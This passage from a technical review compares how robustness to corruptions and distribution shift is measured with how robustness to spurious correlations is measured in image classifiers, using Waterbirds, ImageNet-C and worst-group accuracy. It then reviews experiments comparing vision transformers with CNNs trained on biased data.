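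Gradient descent should eventually correct this, since the max-margin classifier ignores the background here. But the steps shrink as the loss falls, so the weight of the background relative to the bird declines only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time. Halving the ratio reached after 1,000 steps therefore takes about a million steps. Nagarajan and colleagues also showed that a stronger spurious correlation makes the decline slower. The bird still outweighs the background in typical images, but the leftover weight can cause errors when a new bird is harder to recognise or a background is more vivid than those in training.

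One experiment tested statistical skew on its own by making two copies of each image in a dataset, one with a spurious feature that agreed with the label and one with a feature that conflicted with it. The agreeing copies were then repeated until they outnumbered the conflicting ones ten to one. Repeating an image adds no harder examples, so it leaves the geometry unchanged. Even so, both a simple network on MNIST and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 depended more on the spurious feature when trained on the unbalanced set than when trained on the balanced one.

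None of these experiments used a ViT, but the last layer of a ViT is a linear classifier on the class token. If that token carries information about both the bird and the background, the same two effects could plausibly arise there, whatever self-attention does in the earlier layers.

### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Blurring test photographs and placing birds on unusual backgrounds both make the test data differ from the training data. In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to measure the two kinds of difference separately.

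They start from a causal graph with four variables. The image $X$ depends on two sets of features, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, while the label $Y$ depends on $Z_1$ alone. $Z_1$ contains the core features, such as the shape of an aeroplane, and $Z_2$ contains everything else, such as its colour and whether it is in the air. The relation between $Z_1$ and the label is the same in training and test, so any difficulty comes from $Z_2$.

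Let $p$ stand for probabilities in the training data and $q$ for probabilities in the test data. Ye and colleagues divide the possible values $z$ of $Z_2$ into two sets. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the values that occur in only one of the two datasets, so that $p(z)\,q(z) = 0$. The set $\mathcal{T}$ contains the values that occur in both. Diversity shift is

$$D_{div} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z) - q(z)|\,dz$$

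and correlation shift is

$$D_{cor} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\;\sum_{y} |p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)|\,dz.$$

Diversity shift adds up how common the features are that appear in only one of the two datasets. If every training photograph is sharp and every test photograph is blurred, diversity shift is 1. Correlation shift compares $p(y \mid z)$, the probability of label $y$ among training images with feature $z$, with the same probability in the test data. The square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either dataset. Both measures range from 0 to 1 and assume that each label is equally common in training and test.

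In these measures, one kind of shift can hide the other. If the background in Waterbirds is treated as a single feature that is either land or water, both backgrounds occur in training and test, so diversity shift is zero. On land, waterbirds make up 1.6% of the training images and 22% of the test images. On water, they make up 85% and 22%. Land backgrounds account for 74% of the training set and half of the test set. With these numbers, the second formula gives a correlation shift of about 0.35. If every test image were also blurred while every training image was sharp, and blur counted as part of the feature, no combination of background and sharpness would occur in both datasets. Diversity shift would then be 1 and correlation shift 0, even though the backgrounds would be as misleading as before.

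Nobody has a complete list of the features in $Z_2$ for real photographs. Ye and colleagues therefore train a network to predict whether an image and its label come from the training set or the test set. They then estimate the probabilities in the formulas from the features the network learned.

The method was tested on Colored MNIST, in which handwritten digits fall into two classes and are coloured red or green. In one version, the colour that mostly went with one class in training mostly went with the other in the test. The estimated correlation shift was 0.67 and the diversity shift was 0. As the relation between colour and class in the test data was made more like the one in training, correlation shift fell steadily to 0. Another version kept the training relation but added blue, a colour absent from training, to the test digits. Diversity shift was then 0.93 and correlation shift was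 0. By the definition, correlation shift in the reversed version should have been about 0.8, so the estimate is somewhat low, but the method clearly separated the two cases.

The reversal barely changed general measures of the distance between datasets. The earth mover's distance was 0.08 after the reversal and 0.06 when nothing had changed. Maximum mean discrepancy was 0.01 after the reversal and 0.00 with no change, although it jumped to 1.00 when blue appeared. Red and green digits were as common as before, and only their pairing with the classes differed. A colour-based classifier can therefore fail on a test set that is almost identical to the training data by these measures.

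### Two invented classifiers

One Waterbirds classifier could use only the background and another only the bird. On clean images with the same group proportions as the training set, the background classifier would get 4,555 of 4,795 right. If noise made it misread one background in ten, it would keep 90% of those correct answers. It would also get 10% of the minority images right, because their backgrounds suggest the wrong label and misreading them gives the correct one. The total would be about 4,124 correct images, or 86%.

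The bird classifier is 97% accurate in every group on clean images. Telling a gull from a crow requires fine detail, so suppose the same noise reduces its accuracy to 60% in every group.

| Test images | Background classifier | Bird classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Training proportions, clean | 95% | 97% |
| Training proportions, noisy | 86% | 60% |
| Worst group, clean | 0% | 97% |
| Worst group, noisy | 10% | 60% |
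| Equal backgrounds for each bird, clean | 50% | 97% |
| Equal backgrounds for each bird, noisy | 50% | 60% |

When the test set has the same mix of birds and backgrounds as the training set, noise lowers the background classifier's accuracy by 9 points and the bird classifier's by 37, so the background classifier looks far more robust. When each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, noise doesn't change the background classifier's accuracy, because it adds as many errors in two groups as it removes in the others. The background classifier would then get a perfect robustness score if the score measured only lost accuracy, even though it can't recognise birds at all.

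The numbers are invented, but the background classifier is plausible. The ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained for one pass had nearly the same scores on clean images. A forest or a lake also covers much of the picture in broad areas of colour, which probably remain recognisable under noise better than the shape of a bird's bill.

The example shows that neither kind of robustness guarantees the other. Ghosal and Li state that a model robust to occlusion, perturbation and distribution shift need not be robust to spurious correlations, which is half of this claim. The two may still be related in practice, because real networks use a mixture of bird and background. Only experiments that measure both on the same models can show whether they are.

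### Damaging, removing and replacing the background

Corruption tests such as ImageNet-C apply the same corruptions to ordinary test images regardless of label or background. If most gulls in the clean photographs have the sea behind them, most gulls in the blurred ones do too. A model that relies on the sea to recognize gulls benefits from it in both cases, so the test doesn't reveal this reliance.

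Tests that mask part of the image have a similar limitation. Random masks leave some of the background visible, which still predicts the right label. Masks that hide the object, as in the foreground version of PatchDrop, could favour a model that relies on the background, since the background is most of what remains.

Removing the whole background does remove the spurious feature, but the test can still miss a model's dependence on it, because the bird alone may be enough for a correct answer when no background contradicts it. In the example of geometric skew, the odd waterbird contributes $0.2 \times 5/3 = 1/3$ to the score, and a water background adds 2/3, for a total of 1. If the background is blank and contributes nothing, the score is 1/3 and the answer is still right. If the background is land, the score is −1/3 and the answer is wrong.

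Blacking out the background can also cause mistakes because it introduces something unfamiliar, which is a diversity shift. Ordinary photographs rarely show an animal in front of solid black, so a model might fail on the altered image even if it never relied on the original background. Such a test can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is.

Xiao and colleagues included several of these changes in ImageNet-9. One version shows the object on a black background. Another, Mixed-Next, takes the background from the next class in a fixed order, so the background never matches the object's class. Mixed-Rand chooses backgrounds at random, so about one in nine still matches.

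They then trained one network on ordinary pictures and another on Mixed-Rand pictures. The second network was 17.3 points more accurate on the Mixed-Rand test and 22.3 points more accurate on Mixed-Next. The objects were the same in both tests, so the larger difference on Mixed-Next suggests that the ordinary network lost more accuracy when every background conflicted with the object. The Mixed-Rand network's accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across the five versions that contained the object. It was less accurate than the ordinary network on unaltered pictures, where the background is usually a helpful clue.

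### Spurious correlation as a form of distribution shift

A spurious correlation causes trouble only when the test data differ from the training data, so in the wide sense of the term the problem is itself one of distribution shift. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, class spurious correlation more narrowly as a subpopulation shift, in which the proportions of different groups change between training and test. They describe four basic types, where an attribute $a$ is a property such as the background:

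- **Spurious correlation:** the attribute is much more common with one label than it is overall, $p(a \mid y, x_{core}) \gg p(a \mid x_{core})$, in training but not in the test.
- **Attribute imbalance:** one attribute is much more common than another in training, $p(a \mid y, x_{core}) \gg p(a' \mid y, x_{core})$, but not in the test.
- **Class imbalance:** one label is much more common than another in training, $p(y) \gg p(y')$, but not in the test.
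- **Attribute generalisation:** some attributes never occur in training, $p(a \mid y, x_{core}) = 0$, but do occur in the test.

The types come from splitting the probability of a label, given an image, into three factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{core} \mid y)}{P(x_{core})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{core})}{P(a \mid x_{core})} \cdot P(y)$$

The first factor is the evidence from the core features $x_{core}$, which Yang and colleagues assume stays the same between training and test. The second is the evidence from the attribute, and the third is how common the label is.

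Yang and colleagues find the first three types of shift in Waterbirds. The training counts show how much the second and third factors can matter together. Among training images with a land background, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3,498 to 56, or about 62 to 1. This ratio is the product of a factor of about 19 from the link between bird and background and a factor of about 3.3 from landbirds being more common overall. A classifier that weighed all the evidence correctly for the training data would call a bird on land a waterbird only if its appearance favoured that label by more than 62 to 1. This helps explain why waterbirds on land are usually the hardest group, and it means that the spurious correlation isn't the only cause of poor accuracy on them.

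Both kinds of robustness involve distribution shift, so it is more useful to distinguish them by what changes between training and test and by where the model's fault arose. Noise or blur that was absent from training adds new features to the test images and may hide the core features. When a waterbird appears on land, the bird and the background are both familiar, but the frequency with which they occur together has changed.

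*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) also applies the distinction between diversity and correlation shift, but to tabular data rather than images. It describes diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift, an older term for cases where the inputs change but the relation between inputs and labels does not. The paper tests its method only on diversity shift and limits its claim about robustness to that.

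Some failures are hard to classify as a response to perturbation or to a spurious correlation, because how a change looks to a person is not always a good guide to why a model fails. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a ResNet to tell cats from dogs on pictures that mostly had a blue tint, with a minority tinted green. The tint was unrelated to the label. When they tinted every test picture green, accuracy fell by at least 20 points. They traced the failure to a hidden correlation in the training data between the label and a component of the difference between two colour channels, even though the test looks like a simple colour perturbation and the training data already included green-tinted pictures.

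The same problem affects several test sets that researchers have cited as evidence that ViTs are robust. Ye and colleagues estimated both shifts for a range of datasets, including ImageNet-V2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set.

| Dataset | What differs between training and test | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Photographs, art, cartoons and sketches | 0.81 | 0.00 |
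| Terra Incognita | Location of wildlife cameras | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Colored MNIST | Link between colour and digit class | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| CelebA | Link between gender and hair colour | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| NICO | Link between setting and animal or vehicle | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that an earlier CNN mislabelled | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, embroidery and other renditions | 0.06 | 0.21 |
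| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs collected in a similar way | 0.01 | 0.49 |

Most datasets built for research on distribution shift contain almost entirely one kind of shift, and Ye and colleagues found no training method that beat standard training on both kinds. The three ImageNet variants contain both, but each has more correlation shift. A model's score on them therefore partly reflects how it handles changed correlations, but nobody chose those correlations or knows exactly what they are. In Waterbirds, by contrast, a low score on images of waterbirds on land suggests that the model relies on a known cue, the background.

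The estimates for the ImageNet variants are rough. The correlation shift for ImageNet-A has an error margin of 0.05, nearly as large as the estimate itself. The low diversity shift for ImageNet-R is surprising because that dataset replaces photographs with artworks, much as PACS does, and PACS has a diversity shift of 0.81. When Ye and colleagues repeated the PACS measurement with other networks, some estimates came out above 1, which the definition rules out. They also warn that a larger shift doesn't necessarily make a dataset harder. The estimates show that a test set labelled "distribution shift" may contain changed correlations, but they are too rough to show how much of a ViT's lead on ImageNet-A or ImageNet-R comes from handling those changes well.

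## How is each kind of robustness measured?

To measure robustness to shift and perturbation, researchers usually take a model trained on ordinary photographs, give it altered or unfamiliar test images, and count its mistakes. To measure robustness to spurious correlations, they fine-tune a model on data with a known bias and then test it on images where that bias does not hold.

| | Shift and perturbation | Spurious correlations |
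|---|---|---|
| Training data | Ordinary photographs, such as ImageNet, without the test corruptions | Biased data, such as the Waterbirds training set |
| What varies at test time | How the images look or where they come from | Which spurious feature appears with which label |
| Labels needed for the test | Class labels (none for the flip rate) | Class labels and the spurious feature of each image |
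| Usual score | Accuracy on the altered images, or mean corruption error | Worst-group accuracy |

Several scores are in use for each kind, and they can rank the same models differently.

### Accuracy on altered images

The simplest score is accuracy on the altered set, but it depends on which alterations the average includes. ImageNet-C has 15 standard corruption types and four extra ones, each at five severity levels. Bhojanapalli and colleagues average accuracy over all the types and levels. Paul and Chen average over all 19 types but only at the highest severity, which would give a lower number for the same model.

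A model can also do well on altered images because it does well on all images. Retained accuracy accounts for this by dividing accuracy on the altered set by accuracy on the clean set. A model that scores 80% on clean images and 60% on corrupted ones retains 75%. *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers* (2022) calls this the retention rate. *RobustFormer* (2024) calls it relative robustness and writes it as $1 - (A_{clean} - A_{altered})/A_{clean}$, which simplifies to the same ratio. Retained accuracy is not useful by itself, since a model that guesses at random on both sets retains 100%.

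The standard score for ImageNet-C comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), who introduced the dataset in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for example, often hides an object more than a change in brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a CNN from 2012. For a model $f$ and a corruption type $c$, the corruption error is

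$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{AlexNet}}$$

where $E_{s,c}$ is the share of images that a model gets wrong at severity $s$. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 standard types, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and a model that makes half as many errors on every type scores 50.

Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that baselines other than AlexNet would also work. If the baseline gets everything wrong, the mCE is the plain average error. But scores computed with different baselines are not comparable, and *RobustFormer* replaces AlexNet with another baseline.

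The mCE has the same weakness as plain accuracy, because a model can lower it by improving on all images alike. Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative version that counts only the errors that corruption adds:

$$\text{Relative } CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^f - E_{clean}^f\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{AlexNet} - E_{clean}^{AlexNet}\right)}$$

Suppose that AlexNet gets 45% of clean images wrong and 80% of corrupted ones, and consider two invented models:

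| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error on clean images | 40% | 20% |
| Error on corrupted images | 60% | 52% |
| Accuracy on corrupted images | 40% | 48% |
| Corruption error | 75 | 65 |
| Retained accuracy | 67% | 60% |
| Relative corruption error | 57 | 91 |

Model B is more accurate on corrupted images and has the lower corruption error, but model A loses less accuracy, so which one counts as more robust depends on the score. Similarly, among real networks, ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7, well below AlexNet's 100, but Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no progress from AlexNet to the ResNets on the relative score, and even signs of a decline. Most of the improvement in mCE had come from better classification in general.

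Corruption robustness scores apply only if the corruptions are new to the model. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions and ask researchers who do it to state this clearly. They allow training with ordinary augmentation and other kinds of distortion.

### Flip rate

ImageNet-P tests whether a model's answer stays the same under small changes. Each of its sequences starts from one photograph and continues for more than 30 frames, in which the picture might slowly tilt, brighten or slide sideways. The flip probability is the share of steps at which the answer changes. Take $m$ sequences of $n$ frames with the same type of perturbation. If a model's answer changes $k_i$ times over the $n-1$ steps of sequence $i$, its flip probability is

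$$FP = \frac{k_1 + k_2 + \dots + k_m}{m(n-1)}$$

Suppose a model labels five consecutive frames gull, gull, tern, gull, gull. The label changes in two of the four steps, so the flip probability is 0.5. Noise frames have no natural order, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each of them with the clean first frame instead, which would give 0.25 for the same five labels.

A model's flip rate is its flip probability divided by AlexNet's, and the mean flip rate is the average over the ten types of perturbation. The flip rate measures stability, not accuracy. Its calculation does not use the true label, so a model that calls a gull a tern in every frame gets a perfect score.

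### Worst-group accuracy

For spurious correlations, researchers compute the accuracy $A_g$ on each group $g$ and report the lowest, $\min_g A_g$. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) note in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* that researchers still judge training methods for group robustness almost entirely by this number.

Worst-group accuracy is the minimum over groups because the groups' proportions in deployment are unknown. If group $g$ makes up a share $q_g$ of the images, the overall accuracy is $\sum_g q_g A_g$, which is never lower than the smallest $A_g$, whatever the shares. The mCE, by contrast, is an average, so a good result on blur can make up for a poor one on fog.

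Worst-group accuracy is a floor only if the images within each group stay similar. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests methods on Waterbirds when the mix of species within the minority group also changes. The worst-group accuracy of most existing methods dropped notably.

### Which average?

Papers usually report an average next to worst-group accuracy, but they do not all calculate it in the same way. Suppose a model correctly labels 99% of landbirds on land, 80% of landbirds on water, 60% of waterbirds on land and 95% of waterbirds on water. Its worst-group accuracy is 60%. With the training counts as weights, its average is

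$$\frac{3498 \times 99 + 184 \times 80 + 56 \times 60 + 1057 \times 95}{4795} = 96.9$$

Two other sets of weights give much lower averages for the same model:

| Weights | Share of waterbirds on land | Average accuracy | Gap between average and worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training counts | 1.2% | 96.9% | 36.9 points |
| Test counts | 11.1% | 86.8% | 26.8 points |
| Equal for all groups | 25% | 83.5% | 23.5 points |

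Sagawa and colleagues compute average accuracy by weighting each group's accuracy by its number of training images. This undoes the balancing of backgrounds in the test set, so the average estimates the model's accuracy on new images with the same group proportions as the training set. It barely reflects accuracy on the minority groups. If the invented model got every waterbird on land wrong, the average would fall by only 0.7 points. Sagawa and colleagues' three ResNet-50s had average accuracies between 93.8% and 97.3%, but their worst-group accuracies ranged from 6.7% to 60.0%.

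*Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* still used training counts to weight each group's accuracy in the average in 2025. Yang and colleagues also report an average that weights all groups equally, which they call adjusted accuracy.

How the average is computed can make two similar models look very different. In one of Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, a ResNet-50 with standard training had an average accuracy of 97.0% and a worst-group accuracy of 63.7%. Ghosal and Li report 86.3% and 63.5% for a BiT of about the same size, also pre-trained on ImageNet. The worst-group accuracies are almost equal, but the averages differ by nearly 11 points, most likely because Ghosal and Li took the plain average over the test set.

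The choice of average can also change which method scores best. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports both averages for models trained on Waterbirds. One of the methods compared, Just Train Twice, trains a first model and then gives extra weight to the images it misclassified.

| Training | Average, training weights | Average, equal weights | Worst group |
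|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.08% | 88.09% | 70.65% |
| Just Train Twice | 93.05% | 89.56% | 86.18% |

With training weights, Just Train Twice seems to cost 5 points of average accuracy. With equal weights, it gains 1.5.

*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) also measures robustness by the gap between average and worst-group accuracy. As the invented model shows, this gap depends on how the groups are weighted in the average. It also has to be read alongside the accuracies themselves, because a model that is equally bad on every group has no gap.

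Worst-group accuracy can be low for reasons other than the spurious feature. A model that correctly labelled 98% of landbirds and 70% of waterbirds on either background would have a worst-group accuracy of 70%, even though the background had no effect. Comparing groups with the same label isolates the effect of the background. In the earlier invented example, accuracy is 19 points lower for landbirds on water than on land, and 35 points lower for waterbirds on land than on water.

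Worst-group accuracy also doesn't measure precision, the share of images a model assigns to a class that actually belong to it. On the Waterbirds test set, the invented model's precision for waterbirds would be only 68%, because it mistakes so many landbirds on water for waterbirds. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on their worst class. A model that labels images as waterbirds more readily would show this pattern, since it would find more of the waterbirds on land but also mislabel more landbirds.

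### Group labels and the choice of checkpoint

A corruption test needs no extra annotation, because the program that adds a corruption such as fog records which images have it. To measure worst-group accuracy, someone must label the spurious feature in every test image. This is easy in Waterbirds, where the researchers chose the backgrounds. But such labels are rarely available in practice, as Delzer and Bender (2026) note in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They tried to obtain the labels with an automated tool that clusters images by which pixels influenced the model's decision, but it worked poorly when the features were complex or the minority groups were very small.

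Researchers often use group labels earlier in the experiment too. They save versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and use the validation set to choose one, along with settings such as the learning rate. Sagawa and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires group labels for that set. According to Yang and colleagues, even most methods that train without group labels use them at this stage.

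The choice of criterion can change the outcome. Suppose checkpoint A is the invented model above and checkpoint B scores 96%, 88%, 85% and 93% on the same four groups.

| Criterion on the validation set | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, groups in training proportions | 96.9% | 94.9% | A |
| Worst class, groups in training proportions | 93.2% | 92.6% | A |
| Average, groups as in the Waterbirds validation set | 86.8% | 91.3% | B |
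| Worst-group accuracy | 60% | 85% | B |

Worst-class accuracy is the lower of the accuracies on all landbirds and on all waterbirds, so it needs only the ordinary labels. Yang and colleagues tested it and several other criteria for choosing a checkpoint, using many training methods and six datasets. Compared with always picking the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy, choosing by overall accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 15.0 points on average, while choosing by worst-class accuracy lowered it by only 1.8. On CelebA the reductions were 18.6 and 5.0 points. Worst-class accuracy is thus a good substitute in many cases, but it can fail, as in the invented example, because if only 5% of the waterbirds are on land, they hardly affect the accuracy on all waterbirds.

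Choosing a model by its mean validation accuracy works much better on Waterbirds than it would on most real data. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports that its method reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.9% with group labels in the validation set, and 89.3% without them, when the model was chosen by mean validation accuracy. The paper attributes this to a validation set that resembles the test set. Waterbirds on land make up 11% of the validation images, compared with 1.2% of the training images, so errors on them have more effect on the mean.

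A validation set split at random from biased training data is just as biased. Sagawa and colleagues warned that this would make choosing settings by worst-group accuracy harder and noisier. Delzer and Bender ran their comparison under these conditions and found this way of choosing settings unreliable because the validation sets contained so few minority images. They believe earlier studies with plenty of minority images for validation overestimated how well the methods would work in practice.

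### Sampling error in small groups

Worst-group accuracy is often measured on few images, because the worst group is usually small. If a model's true accuracy on a group is $p$ and the test set contains $n$ images of that group, the standard error of the measured accuracy is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The table shows this standard error for a true accuracy of 60%, using the group counts in *Mind the GAP*.

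| Group and set | Images | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land, test set | 642 | 1.9 points |
| Blond men in CelebA, test set | 180 | 3.7 points |
| Waterbirds on land, validation set | 133 | 4.2 points |
| Waterbirds on land, validation set of the same size in training proportions | 14 | 13.1 points |

With 14 images, classifying one bird differently changes the score by about 7 percentage points, so the score can distinguish two checkpoints only if they differ greatly.

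This error comes only from the choice of test images, and retraining the model adds more variation. Yang and colleagues repeated standard training on Waterbirds with three random seeds, and worst-group accuracy averaged 69.1% with a standard deviation of 4.7 points. A lead of 2 or 3 points from a single run is therefore weak evidence of greater robustness.

Taking the minimum also lowers the score. If a model's true accuracy were 90% on each of four groups with 133 test images each, the lowest measured accuracy would average about 87%, because at least one group would usually score below 90% by chance. Octadion and colleagues saw this effect in coverage, which is how often a model's set of possible labels includes the right one. After they adjusted the sets separately for each group, mean coverage over the groups was 90.24%, close to the 90% target. The lowest group was still 1.8 to 4.5 points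 below the mean, about the gap expected from chance alone.

ImageNet-C has less of this problem, since each score averages over thousands of images and many corruptions.

### Changing only the background

Two other measures compare accuracy on the same kind of object against different backgrounds. One is the background gap, which Xiao and colleagues defined on ImageNet-9 as accuracy with matching backgrounds (Mixed-Same) minus accuracy with random backgrounds (Mixed-Rand). About one random background in nine matches the object, so the gap is roughly 8/9 of the difference in accuracy between matching and conflicting backgrounds.

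The background gap fits neither column of the table at the start of this section, because researchers usually compute it for models trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, as in a corruption test, but vary a spurious feature. It requires no group labels or planted bias, and it measures how much a model depends on the background correlations already in ImageNet. For the models that Xiao and colleagues tested, the gap was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points after training only on photographs from the nine broad classes, a difference they could not explain.

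The other is Ghosal and Li's consistency measure, which applies to models fine-tuned on Waterbirds. They cut out each bird and paste it onto a water background and a land background. For $N$ such pairs $(x_i, \bar{x}_i)$ with label $y_i$, the consistency of a model $\hat{f}$ is

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{f}(x_i) = \hat{f}(\bar{x}_i) \text{ and } \hat{f}(x_i) = y_i\right]}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{f}(x_i) = y_i\right]}$$

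where $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it does not. The result is the share of correct answers that survive a change of background. If a model gets 1,000 birds right in the first picture of each pair and 900 of these right in the second, its consistency is 90%. Both pictures are composites, so traces of pasting should not favour either one.

Consistency needs to be read together with accuracy. A model that answers "landbird" every time has a consistency of 100%, because its correct answers never change. Consistency can also depend on which picture comes first. Suppose the invented model gets 95% of waterbirds right on water and 60% right on land, and every bird it gets right on land it also gets right on water. Its consistency on waterbirds is then 60/95, or 63%, if the water picture comes first, and 100% if the land picture does.

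Ghosal and Li used 11,788 pairs, which is the number of images in the Waterbirds training, validation and test sets combined. This suggests that the pairs include birds the models had seen in fine-tuning. If so, the measure probably overstates how consistent the models would be on new birds.

The formula closely resembles the scores for perturbations. If $x_i$ is the original picture and $\bar{x}_i$ the altered one, consistency is one minus the flip probability, computed only over pictures that the model first classified correctly. Retained accuracy differs only in that it also counts pictures that the model got wrong before the change and right after it. What is changed in the picture determines which kind of robustness the formula measures. If the pictures were blurred instead of given new backgrounds, it would measure robustness to blur.

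Noise added to only part of an image can test whether a model relies on spurious features. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) uses noise tests on two datasets, RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet-1M, to compare a model's sensitivity to core and spurious features. If noise on the background harms a model's performance more than noise on the object, the model presumably relies heavily on the background. ImageNet-C applies the same kind of noise to the whole image, so its scores cannot measure this reliance.

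## How do vision transformers fare when the training data are biased?

Ghosal, Ming and Li fine-tuned ViTs and CNNs on Waterbirds and two other biased datasets. In their March 2022 preprint, they reported that ViTs were more robust to spurious correlations than CNNs after pre-training on a large dataset, but much less robust after pre-training on a smaller one. In the journal version, Ghosal and Li give more weight to pre-training data and model size, and less to the choice between ViTs and CNNs. Other groups have since repeated parts of the comparison and found little difference between ViTs and CNNs.

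### ViT against Big Transfer

The main experiment compared three sizes of ViT with three BiT networks, the enlarged ResNets that Paul and Chen had also used. All six models were pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. Ghosal and Li fine-tuned them on Waterbirds with standard training, which does nothing to counter the bias, and ran each experiment three times. The table shows the mean results as percentages.

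| Model | Parameters (millions) | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 86.1 | 96.8 | 89.3 | 93.9 |
| ViT-S/16 | 21.8 | 96.3 | 85.5 | 93.3 |
| ViT-Ti/16 | 5.6 | 89.5 | 71.7 | 77.6 |
| BiT-M-R50x3 | 211 | 94.9 | 80.5 | 92.9 |
| BiT-M-R101x1 | 42.5 | 94.1 | 77.5 | 92.2 |
| BiT-M-R50x1 | 23.5 | 92.1 | 75.1 | 88.9 |

On the worst group, ViT-B/16 beat the largest BiT by almost 9 points with less than half as many parameters. ViT-S/16 beat the BiT closest to it in size by 10 points. The standard deviation over the three runs was below 2 points for every model, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The smallest ViT did worse than all three BiTs. It was the only model that failed to fit the training data, with 81.6% accuracy on its worst training group. Ghosal and Li attribute its poor result to its small capacity.

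The families differ much less in consistency, the share of correct answers that stay correct when the background changes. ViT-B/16 led the largest BiT by only 1 point. One likely reason is the mix of birds in the 11,788 pairs. If the pairs cover the whole of Waterbirds, as their number suggests, 77% of them show landbirds, so mistakes on waterbirds in front of land have little effect on the overall score.

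On CelebA, where the label was grey hair and the spurious feature was gender, ViT-B/16 reached 94.1% on the worst group and the largest BiT reached 89.8%. ViT-S/16 and the smallest BiT scored 91.5% and 87.7%, each with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so the difference between these two is less certain. Men made up 80% of the grey-haired people in training, a weaker correlation than in Waterbirds.

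Ghosal and Li also tested the Waterbirds models on scenes of land and water with no bird in them. A model that relies on backgrounds should respond to such a scene much as it does to a bird picture. They computed a score from each model's outputs and measured how often a random bird picture scored higher than a random empty scene. Guessing would give 50%. ViT-B/16 reached 91.0% and the largest BiT 59.0%. In a similar test on CelebA, with bald men in place of the empty scenes, the two models were close, at 88.4% and 85.3%, and the smallest ViT had the lowest figure, 72.7%.

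The third dataset was a version of Colored MNIST in which the background colour correlated with the digit. ViT-B/16 gave matching answers within every pair of test images after random changes of colour. However, the test backgrounds used ten new shades, and some test digits were black, whereas all training digits were white. The test therefore mainly measures robustness to diversity shift, and is less informative about how a model behaves when a digit appears on a colour associated with a different digit in training. In the equivalent of the empty-scene test, with unfamiliar digits on familiar background colours, ViT-B/16 scored 98.8% and the largest BiT 84.1%, so the ViTs' clear lead in that test was not limited to Waterbirds.

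### More pre-training data

All of these models had the advantage of being pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. In the journal version, Ghosal and Li compared two transformer families and two CNN families, each pre-trained on either ImageNet-1k (the ordinary ImageNet) or ImageNet-21k. DeiT-III is a later version of DeiT with a new training recipe. The table shows worst-group accuracy (%) on Waterbirds.

| Model | Type | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k |
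|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Base | Transformer | 61.7 | 87.5 |
| Swin-Small | Transformer | 62.5 | 83.2 |
| Swin-Tiny | Transformer | 50.7 | 78.5 |
| DeiT-III-Base | Transformer | 69.6 | 82.5 |
| DeiT-III-Medium | Transformer | 69.8 | 80.8 |
| DeiT-III-Small | Transformer | 65.1 | 76.2 |
| BiT-R50x3 | CNN | 60.3 | 80.5 |
| BiT-R101x1 | CNN | 64.9 | 77.5 |
| BiT-R50x1 | CNN | 63.5 | 75.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | CNN | 66.1 | 76.7 |
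| ConvNeXt-S | CNN | 67.6 | 74.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T | CNN | 63.2 | 69.6 |

All twelve models scored higher when pre-trained on ImageNet-21k than on ImageNet-1k, by between 6 and 28 points. Swin-Base, for example, scored 87.5% with ImageNet-21k and 61.7% with ImageNet-1k. Most of these gains are larger than the differences between transformers and CNNs pre-trained on the same data. With ImageNet-1k, the two families' scores overlap. DeiT-III did best, but the Swin models did worse than the ConvNeXts.

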